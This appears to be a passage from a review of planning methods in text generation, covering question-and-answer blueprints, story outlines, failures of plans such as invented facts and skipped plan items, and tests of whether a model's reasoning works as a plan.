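Readers did not clearly prefer the planned summaries. For answers to search questions, annotators who judged relevance and fluency chose the unplanned model's summary as the best 49% of the time and the summary planned sentence by sentence 30% of the time. For summaries of TV episodes, the figures were 42% and 44%.

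A blueprint is easy to edit. In one example, the model wrote that the Old English Bulldog "is no extinct", and its plan contained the same error. After a user changed a question in the plan and added another, the model wrote that the breed is now extinct and had been bred for fighting. *Text-Blueprint* (2023) let users make such edits in a web application. *Learning to Plan and Generate Text with Citations* (2024) used blueprints for answers that cite their sources. One version of the model writes its own questions, and the other copies them from questions prepared for the retrieved passages, so at least one passage should answer each copied question.

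### Outlines for stories and other long texts

*Plan-and-Write* (2019) planned a short story as a sequence of words before writing the sentences. Song (2026), in *A Multi-Framework Comparison of Outline Stages in Long-Form Generation with LLMs*, reports that a related method that also revised the text improved quality by 10–50% in user studies. Re3 (2022) and DOC (2023) extended the idea to longer stories. Re3 repeatedly prompted the model with the plan and the story so far, and DOC used a more detailed outline to control each passage.

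Recent systems still use explicit outlines. *STORYTELLER* (2025) writes each block of a story from a fixed set of plot events. It did well in comparisons judged by GPT-4o, which is weaker evidence than a test with human readers. Song describes other systems that write a five-act outline, generate events and then reorder them, or set a word count for each paragraph.

Song used the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, to test four outline systems and three methods without an outline on single chapters, sets of chapters and whole books. No method was best throughout. SuperWriter, which sets word counts, came first for single chapters of a required length but lost its advantage on whole books. The ranking of the outlines matched the ranking of the finished texts only moderately, so a good outline is not a reliable sign of a good text.

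These results are tentative. The methods worked from existing texts instead of short prompts, the same model wrote and judged the outputs, and only a small subset of cases included finished texts. Some prompts for the methods without an outline also contained leftover Chinese placeholders, which may have put those methods at a disadvantage.

In *Agents' Room* (2024), some agents plan a story and others write its parts. Human raters preferred the versions with writing agents to ordinary generation. The two best versions were one with only writing agents and one with both kinds of agent, so dividing up the writing may have mattered at least as much as the plan.

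### Bad plans and ignored plans

A model can follow an invented plan perfectly. In an example from Narayan, Maynez and colleagues, the blueprint includes a question about the year Abraham Verghese's novel *Cutting for Stone* won the Man Booker Prize, with the answer 2007. The summary repeats this claim, although the novel appeared in 2009 and never won the prize. The sentence would score well on a measure of agreement between plan and text, so a checker has to compare the plan with the source.

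Plans can also be badly organised. In one baseball report by Puduppully and Lapata's system, the planner chose the first half of the fifth inning twice, and the text repeated its description of the Red Sox loading the bases. *GraphPlan* (2021) found a similar weakness in stories. Human raters gave the stories low marks for logic when a network wrote the list of events itself, and higher marks when the system built the list from a graph of events that followed one another in real stories.

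The text may also depart from a good plan. In summaries of TV episodes, annotators found that the sentence-by-sentence blueprint model left out 12% of its planned questions and answers and contradicted about 3%. The version that planned the whole summary first left out 27%. Moryossef and colleagues' network included every planned name in 98.9% of sentences on subjects covered in its training data, but in only 66.7% of sentences on other subjects.

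Even a text that keeps to the planned subjects can get a figure wrong. Puduppully and Lapata's system produced a summary saying that the Lakers made 30% of their three-point shots, but the table gave 24% for the Lakers and 30% for their opponents. Checking the text against an outline that lists only "Lakers, three-point shooting" would not catch this error, so a plan for a factual report should include the values themselves.

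### Reasoning instead of an explicit plan

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning often includes an informal outline. *LongWriter-Zero* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train two versions of a model for long writing tasks, one that reasoned first and one that answered directly. The reasoning version scored lower at first, while it was learning the format, but later overtook the other. It also kept closer to the requested length. The paper attributes the improvement to planning.

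This comparison does not isolate the effect of planning. The model's thinking grew longer during training, so it also used more computation, and the scores came from the same automatic judges that supplied the training reward. Song's study compares step-by-step reasoning with explicit outlines, but its reasoning method was a single prompt with an instruction to think step by step, which poorly represents a model trained to reason.

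*A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (Xu, Zeng and Zhao, 2026) suggests a better test, from image generation. The study kept the image generator and its random seeds the same but replaced the reasoning that normally comes before an image. One sentence from an unrelated model, naming the subject and a few identifying details, worked as well as the generator's own plan and was a third to a sixth as long. Cutting the plans at the text encoder's length limit left 272 of 286 images exactly the same, so much of the planning text had never reached the image generator.

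A language model can read its whole plan, so the result may not carry over to text, but the method does. A developer can keep the model, data and decoding fixed and replace the plan with something else:

| Replacement | What it would mean if the text were just as good |
|---|---|
| Irrelevant text of the same length | The gain came from extra computation |
| The planned facts in random order | The plan helped by selecting facts, and its order added little |
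| Free reasoning of the same length | The explicit format did not improve the writing |
| The original plan without the source check | The check added nothing |

Even if free reasoning works as well in the third test, an explicit plan may still be useful when accuracy matters, because software can compare a short list of facts with a table and delete the unsupported ones before the model writes. This is harder with free reasoning, which may contain guesses and statements that the model later retracts.
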